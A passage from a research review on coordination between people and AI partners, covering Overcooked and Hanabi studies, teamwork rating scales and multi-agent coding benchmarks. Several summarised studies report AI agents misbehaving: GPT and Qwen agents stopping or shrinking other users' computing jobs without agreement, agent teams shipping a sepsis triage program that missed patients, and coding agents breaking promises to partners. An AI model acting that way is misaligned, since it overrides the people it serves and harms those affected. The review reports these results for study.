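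This improvement fits either explanation, because unusual partners also lead an agent into unusual states. Gessler and colleagues' experiment separates the two explanations better, since it changed the state in which practice began but not the partner. The distinction may matter less when players can see each other and mistakes do little harm, because an agent that is good at recovering can start with the wrong convention and still do well.

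A small gap can also be misleading. *Cramped Room* had almost no gap, even with ordinary training, but Gessler and colleagues found that agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration struggled there when a person left plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, while others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion.

### What Overcooked V2 adds

Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 so that varied practice would not be enough. In the original game, each kitchen always starts the same way and every action has a fixed result. Two players could memorise a good sequence of moves and perform it without looking, so hiding part of the kitchen would not necessarily make the game harder. So besides restricting each cook's view, the new version picks the recipe at random, displays it in one place and can randomise where the cooks start.

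The six kitchens differ in how a cook who can see the recipe can pass it on:

- In the two *Grounded Coordination* kitchens, the cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other cook, at a cost in points.
- In the two *Test-time* kitchens, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can develop a code by trial and error.
- In the two *Demo Cook* kitchens, they have neither, and the informed cook must show what is needed by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

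Varied starts helped much less here. They raised the average cross-play score from 36 to 112 in *Demo Cook Simple* but added no more than 38 points in any other kitchen, and four of the six averages were still below zero. An agent may have seen every arrangement of the kitchen and still not know what an unfamiliar partner means by leaving an onion on the middle counter. Chirra and colleagues have since reached high cross-play scores in all six kitchens with programs written by language models, so the task is hard but possible.

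The gap is also a flawed measure on its own. In *Test-time Wide*, varied starts reduced it from 220 to 142, mostly because agents did worse with their own copies. Cross-play rose by only 18 points, from −30 to −12. Agents that can barely cook with anyone will have a very small gap, so a study should report the cross-play score as well.

### Counting what partners do for each other

A pair can score highly without working together. In *Counter Circuit*, one cook can make soup alone while the other stands idle, and both get the same points as if they had made it together. People may also make up for an unhelpful agent by doing more themselves.

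Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore counted how often one partner's action made possible an action by the other. They describe each action with a notation from automated planning. For an action *a*, pre(*a*) lists what must be true before a player can take it, and add(*a*) lists what becomes true afterwards. A giver's action enables a later one by the receiver when

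add(a_giver) ⊆ pre(a_receiver)

When one cook puts an onion on the counter, that meets a condition for the other to pick it up. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must contribute to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a soup. Second, the giver can't get the object back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before, so two cooks who pass an onion back and forth earn no credit.

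The researchers compared *Forced Coordination*, where cooperation is required, with *Counter Circuit*, where it is optional. They tested four agents that had learned by practising with a varied pool of partners. Two were fictitious co-play and MEP, which earlier trials had also used. HSP adds partners with preferences of their own, and COLE is another method of the same general kind. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, used five for a pilot, and had a final sample of 31. Most of those they recruited had never played Overcooked. The averages with people were:

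| Agent | Optional: score | Constructive handovers | Attempts unanswered | Required: score | Constructive handovers | Attempts unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was required, but only 0.19 where it was optional. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about two thirds in the first case and less than 4 per cent in the second.

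The high correlation is limited evidence that the score measures teamwork. In *Forced Coordination*, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, all four agents averaged almost exactly four handovers per soup, so counting handovers is nearly the same as counting soups. The score therefore shows that the partners passed things to each other, as the layout required, but not how well they anticipated each other.

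The low correlation also needs careful interpretation, because handovers are only one kind of teamwork. Biswas and colleagues deliberately leave out pooled work, in which partners contribute separately to a common result. Two cooks who sensibly take one pot each could score well with no handovers. The researchers also don't count stepping aside to let a partner pass. The result shows that the score is a poor guide to how much partners rely on each other's actions in *Counter Circuit*, but a pair with few handovers may still have coordinated well.

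In the same kitchen, the agents did not respond to 70 to 98 per cent of people's attempts at cooperation. The measure counts an action, such as putting an onion on the counter, as an attempt if the partner could have used it. Some people probably put an onion down just to free their hands, so the true rate of ignored attempts may be lower.

A shared score can expose an agent that doesn't cooperate, provided that its test partner relies on cooperation. In one test, a scripted partner put onions on the middle counter, and the agent only had to cook and serve them. COLE ignored 89 per cent of these offers and MEP 76 per cent, while HSP and fictitious co-play ignored every one. The pairs with HSP and fictitious co-play scored zero, and the other two averaged 36 and 43. All four agents had scored between 60 and 120 with copies of themselves.

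### Preferred partners in Hanabi

Players in Hanabi can't see their own cards, so there is less scope for one player to do all the work. If high scores go with good teamwork in any game, they should in this one. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written SmartBot with an agent trained by Other-Play. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without being told which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player.

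Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the Other-Play agent. Three participants reached 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. One participant complained that Other-Play ignored hints, saying "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

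The preference came mainly from experienced players. Novices rated the two agents about equally, while the 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower. Experienced players know what a competent partner would do, so they may notice odd moves that a beginner would miss.

Four years later, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger trial, with 241 participants and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game in each set was practice. Participants received $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set, they answered questions about teamwork, trust, predictability and how well each partner understood the other. The researchers added six of the answers to get a teamwork rating out of 35.

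They then looked for anything that could predict this rating. One of the eight agents moved at random, and it affected the results so much that they calculated the correlations with and without it:

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Inter-seed cross-play | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with agents trained or written in other ways | 0.37 | 0.05 |
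| How much one player's move reveals about the partner's next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card the agent knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card the agent knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

When the random agent is excluded, the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of their partner. An extra ten points in a game was associated with only two more points on the rating. Chance may explain some of this weakness, because each person played only three scored games with an agent and the order of the cards makes a large difference. But the score was only weakly related to the ratings even though people had a direct financial interest in it.

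Siu and colleagues note that an agent's scores with other AI agents predicted ratings about as well as its scores with the people who gave the ratings. This comparison is less secure. The study has 482 ratings, but each measure taken from AI-only games has just one value per agent, so the last column is based on only seven agents. Any other difference between those agents could produce the same pattern. Three of the seven are levels of off-belief learning, which probably resemble one another in many ways.

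The same caution applies to the penalty for bad moves. With the random agent excluded, Siu and colleagues calculate that an agent's rating would fall by 9 points, or 26 per cent, if it discarded a card it knew was playable in one more of every hundred moves. But none of the remaining agents made this mistake in more than about half a per cent of moves, so the estimate extends beyond the data. With the random agent included, the same increase would lower the rating by about 2.5 points.

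More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent came after the agent played a card that wouldn't fit, even though it had enough information to avoid the mistake. Such plays made up about 1 per cent or less of moves when the agents played with one another. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13 per cent came after the agent threw away a playable card despite having enough information to identify it as playable. The researchers gave no examples of a questionable move, so participants decided for themselves what counted as one.

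The 2025 trial also revises the earlier finding about learned agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, which shows that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues see this as largely consistent with their 2021 study, but people clearly preferred SmartBot in that study. The mix of participants may explain the difference, since about two thirds of the 2021 participants were experienced players and the novices showed no preference.

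### Scales for rating a partner

To supplement scores with ratings, researchers need questions that measure the same thing across studies. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total (*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 2026). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example on whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the respondent's own contribution and the partner's.

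In one of the studies, 94 students played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average ratings were:

| | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, whole scale | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
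| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Both scales clearly separate the learned agent from the other two partners. They don't show that people dislike learned agents in general, because this one had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually play worse with anyone else. The human partner's small advantage may also have come partly from people knowing it was human, since Attig and colleagues revealed whether the partner was a person or a program after the games but before the questions.

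In the third row, people rated their own contribution about equally high whoever they played with, which suggests a limit to what people can report. Hanabi gives players no choice about whether to cooperate, so there may have been little variation to report, but people may also tend to think of themselves as cooperative.

Two questionnaire statements about putting the shared goal ahead of one's own worked badly in Hanabi. Answers to one had almost no relation to the rest of the scale, and people were unusually unsure how to answer the other. Attig and colleagues suggest that such statements make little sense when the game gives both players the same goal. A questionnaire for common-payoff games therefore can't just reuse questions from studies of ordinary teams, where people often have to set their own aims aside.

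The scales measure how a person perceives cooperation after a short encounter. Researchers still need to test whether high ratings go with good performance, and Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with scores, error rates and how often people override an AI partner's suggestions.

### Keeping the score and improving the test

A defender of scores can reply that the score is the stated objective, whatever people think of their partner. The researchers explain the rules and the players agree to them. If someone scores 70 points with one partner and 35 with another, the first partner has helped more, even if its moves were irritating. Similarly, most people would want the rescue team that saved more lives, and would care less about what its members thought of one another.

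This argument is convincing as long as the score captures everything at stake and disliking a partner doesn't eventually lower the score. In the 2021 trial, some people became so frustrated with the Other-Play agent that they gave up trying to work with it. A person who stops giving useful hints will lose points in later games, but three games may be too few for the loss to appear. Ratings could therefore matter even to someone who cares only about points.

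The payment in the 2025 trial doesn't show how people would weigh a higher score against a partner they like. It depended on the average score across both agents, so scoring five more points per game with one of them was worth only $2.50. Participants also couldn't choose their partner. A more revealing trial would let people choose a partner for another set of games and pay them well for every point. Some people who disliked the Other-Play agent might still choose it.

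Better tasks can remove some of the ambiguity without a new measure. Overcooked V2 makes it harder to mistake lack of experience for a clash of conventions, and the scripted partner in *Counter Circuit* exposes agents that ignore offers of help. Having people also play alone, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft, would show how much the partner added. But a task with two players doesn't necessarily test teamwork. In *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark inspired by Overcooked, one AI model controls both cooks. The five models tested completed between 7.5 and 35 per cent of orders, but these scores reflect planning and visual understanding more than the ability to work with someone else. The paper notes that its metrics cover outcomes and valid commands but don't directly measure the quality of coordination.

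Another option is to reward the behaviour that the score misses. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of their methods with

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_teaming measures constructive handovers. The agents learned to make more of them, and their task scores stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the results are preliminary and come from training, with no live trial of the new agents. Since the extra handovers didn't raise the score, it is also unclear whether people would benefit from them. An agent rewarded for handovers may pass an onion when it would be quicker to carry it, and the rule against passing in circles prevents only the most obvious abuse.

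Siu and colleagues propose a similar mixture for Hanabi that rewards a high score and penalises moves that look like mistakes. They don't expect one formula to suit every task, since even their best measures predicted ratings only moderately. For example, people may like a partner that varies its moves in Hanabi but want one that repeats the same action on a production line.

Penalising an agent for apparent mistakes can discourage good moves when the person judging them is wrong. Siu and colleagues mention the 37th move of a 2016 go match in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Observers first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. An agent trained to avoid anything that looks foolish would never play such a move. Siu and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead explain its reasoning beforehand, but Hanabi's rules forbid such conversation,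 so their experiments couldn't test whether an explanation would be enough.

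## Whether working human-AI teams resemble common-payoff games

Hanabi restricts how partners communicate, but few jobs do. A programmer who doubts a coding agent's plan can ask it to explain, or ask for a smaller change or more tests. But partners at work may not share the same payoff, as they do in these games. Both can want working code and still disagree about how much time and money to spend on it and how much risk to accept.

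### A programmer and a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault. The agent can make a small change or rewrite the whole module, and the programmer can review the result carefully or give it a quick look. Either version passes the tests, but a bug may escape them. Assume that the fix is worth $200 to the company, an escaped bug costs $1,000, and the programmer's time costs $1 a minute. The company's expected gain is:

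| | Careful review | Quick look |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | $160 (30 minutes, 1% risk of a bug) | $145 (5 minutes, 5% risk) |
| Rewrite | $90 (90 minutes, 2% risk) | $40 (10 minutes, 15% risk) |

If the developer trained the agent only to pass tests, the agent gets the same reward in all four cells. Its training therefore does not favour the small change, even though a rewrite leaves the company at least $70 worse off.

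The programmer's interests also differ from the company's. A programmer with a deadline may feel the full cost of every extra minute but, through blame, only a tenth of the damage from a bug. Reviewing the small change carefully takes 25 more minutes and prevents $40 of expected damage, but the programmer feels only $4 of that. The programmer therefore gives it a quick look, and the company gets $145 instead of $160. An agent that fully shared the programmer's payoff, as in an assistance game, would write the small change but have no reason to object to the quick look.

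The games leave out most of what causes trouble here:

| Feature | Live trials in Hanabi and Overcooked | Programmer and coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Costs neither player any points | The programmer spends time on review, and the company pays for computing |
| Blame | A bad result lowers both scores equally | The programmer answers for the code |
| Talking | Fixed hints or none | Open conversation, written notes and tests |
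| Time together | A minute to about 20 games | Possibly months |
| Goal | A fixed scoring rule | The programmer may revise it after seeing a first version |
| Interests served | The score | Those of the programmer, the company and the agent's developer, in some mixture |

Months of work don't guarantee that conventions build up, either. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new session of a coding agent starts without memory of earlier ones. The programmer may therefore have to write an agreement down or make it again.

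Much research on human-AI teams resembles the games more than the programmer's job. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers and found that the usual experiment pairs one person with one AI in a game they try to win. People managed others in 20 studies and AI did so in two, while AI gave advice in 32. No study had people and AI deliberately take opposing sides, so none involved negotiation. Many papers didn't state how long the team would last, so the reviewers had to guess whether a real version of the task would happen only once. The review covers only papers up to April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it describes a research field rather than workplaces.

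### Coding agents with a shared goal

The best evidence that a shared goal is not enough for coordination comes from teams with no human members. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and the pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

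Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. The paired agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. Khatua and colleagues attribute this to agents settling who would edit which lines without settling what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed the values that their code would use.

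The researchers also read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. Only the remaining 26 per cent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

Results with newer models are mixed. In May, the project's website, CooperBench (2026), reported a rerun with GPT-5.5 in which the two agents could also exchange code. Du and colleagues give results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks:

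| Arrangement | GPT-5.5, about 650 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | 56% | 55% |
| Two equal partners | 51% | 28% |
| Two agents with added structure | 61% | 60% |

For GPT-5.5, the gap between one agent and two equal partners is now small enough that chance could explain it. The new ability to exchange code may have contributed as much to this change as the better model did. For Claude Opus 4.6, two partners still do worse than one agent, by as much as in January. Both models have successors, so the gap may have changed again. The success rates are also uncertain, because Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken and left them out of their own comparisons.

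The added structure differed between the two columns. For GPT-5.5, one agent led and combined both features, and the two agents shared a task list and a scratchpad. For Claude Opus 4.6, the partners stayed equal but worked under rules that the software enforced. Having a lead solved the problem of equal partners accommodating each other too much. In 32 per cent of the GPT-5.5 pairs without a lead, the agents copied each other's work until both held identical code, typically with one feature missing.

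Adding agents can lower a team's success rate. On 46 of the January tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on planning physical tasks, found a smaller average drop, from 49 to 43 per cent, and the strongest models hardly declined.

### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also deliver working software that makes a choice a single agent would have avoided. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The targets were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500,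 so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents knew both targets and had to decide which to favour.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. The difference was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. But greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

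Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it once they had noticed. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points.

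This analysis probably overstates how much the three behaviours explain. The language model that labelled them had been shown how each program performed, which may have affected its labels even though it had to quote evidence for each one. Most of the reduction also came from attempted fixes, which are close to the outcome itself. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

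The remedies are better evidence because the researchers assigned them deliberately. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this arrangement brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent.

The experiment resembles a common-payoff game in that no agent had a private aim. But the instructions didn't give a dollar value for a missed case, so the agents had no single score to maximise. The teams' programs saved money by treating fewer patients, so someone who cared only about the budget would have judged them better.

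### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users want different things. One of their settings extends the programmer's case to four programmers. Each wants an agent to repair a change and merge it into shared code before a release deadline, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all four. In other settings, researchers share a computing budget, or urgent patients need places in a full clinic. The table compares a single agent that serves everyone with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can talk. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out, and the others are percentages of the best possible result:

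| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

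The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request in one place, so divided interests may not fully explain why the teams did worse. Several of the remedies gave the agents information or a procedure, while each still served its own user. In the code-merging setting, teams reached 97 per cent when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead began by dropping the least important change. In the clinic, three extra instructions, such as not to put off an urgent patient with an alternative, raised Opus 5's team from 71 to 95 per cent. The personal assistants often placed the order before reading the message containing the request. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46 per cent for trying again.

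So a good part of the loss looks like ordinary miscoordination. To isolate the effect of divided interests, the researchers would need a team in which each agent saw only one request but worked for the whole group.

Some behaviour does look like conflict. In the budget setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs without. In a common-payoff game, this interference would be good play, but a researcher whose job was stopped might object to it.

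### Experiments with people

These failures among agents may not carry over to teams with a human member, who can notice a problem and take charge. The broadest evidence about people comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

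The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures from each of two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

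People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. This resembles a programmer approving an agent's change, but not Overcooked, where neither cook can veto the other's move.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Their 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, yet the pattern is the same. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with the earlier ones, so the result doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. The 0.35 figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments tested the AI alone. The gains tended to be larger where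 people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Some human-AI teams do outperform both partners. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly alone, and with GPT-4o they did better than either had done alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, mixed groups of clinicians and AI systems diagnosed more accurately than groups of either kind alone, because the clinicians and AI systems made different errors that cancelled out. That gain comes from pooling different opinions and doesn't require the partners to anticipate each other, the skill that Hanabi and Overcooked test.

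People's beliefs about a partner can also affect a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with an apparent AI member, even though a human expert was controlling it. The difference was not significant on easy tasks. Hiding the partner's identity, as Hu and colleagues did in Hanabi, removes this effect, but a programmer working with an AI agent nearly always knows that it is an AI.

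Fewer experiments set private gain against team success. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* describes an online game for human-AI teams in which a selfish action earns a player more but drains the team's shared resources. Cooperation stayed stable when players began with similar motives and fluctuated when they didn't. Messages helped by reducing doubt about a teammate's motives or skill. When teammates' motives stayed misaligned, even cooperative players eventually received low trust ratings. The project summary gives the direction of these effects but no figures to show their size.

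People and AI can also respond differently to the same incentives. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a game in which players repeatedly choose between roads. The same warning led people to take the less-crowded road and GPT agents to avoid it. A city that used such agents to predict how drivers would react to a traffic warning would predict the opposite of their actual reaction.

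### What a programmer could take from the games

Predictability seems the safest lesson to apply at work. In Khatua and colleagues' tests, 29 per cent of the pairs that shared a plan in the first message had clashing edits, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Successful pairs also named more files and line numbers. A programmer likewise needs to know what an agent is about to change, and reading a short plan takes much less effort than reviewing a rewrite.

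Conventions should help as well. Hanabi players have to rely on each other to remember them, but partners at work can write them down or build them into their tools. Du and colleagues gave new teams of agents working rules from earlier teams, for example that someone must review any change to code that others rely on. New teams passed 25 per cent of the tests without the rules, 35 per cent with the rules as text, and 41 per cent when the software also enforced them.

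The lesson about adapting to a partner is more doubtful. People do need to learn what an AI is good at, but most experiments give them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations from the AI were associated with better combined performance when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. The comparison is tentative because the studies differed in other ways, but it suggests that experiments that pair people with an AI for a few minutes without feedback, as is common, underestimate what people can achieve with practice.

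However, an agent that adapts to a person can pick up the person's bad habits. If the programmer in the example gives everything a quick look, an agent that learns from approvals has no reason to make careful review easier. In a common-payoff game, adapting to a partner's habits can raise only the score that both players want, but at work it can raise the approval rate while leaving the company with the bugs.

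Researchers could add some of the missing features to the games. Each player could receive *R* − *c*ᵢ, where *R* is the score for the soups and *c*ᵢ is player *i*'s own effort. Overcooked would then be a mixed-motive game with the same kitchens and recipes, and a cook could gain by leaving the walking to someone else. Letting one player change the recipe halfway through would test whether an agent notices a new goal. Blame is harder to reproduce because it depends on what people outside the team expect of each partner.
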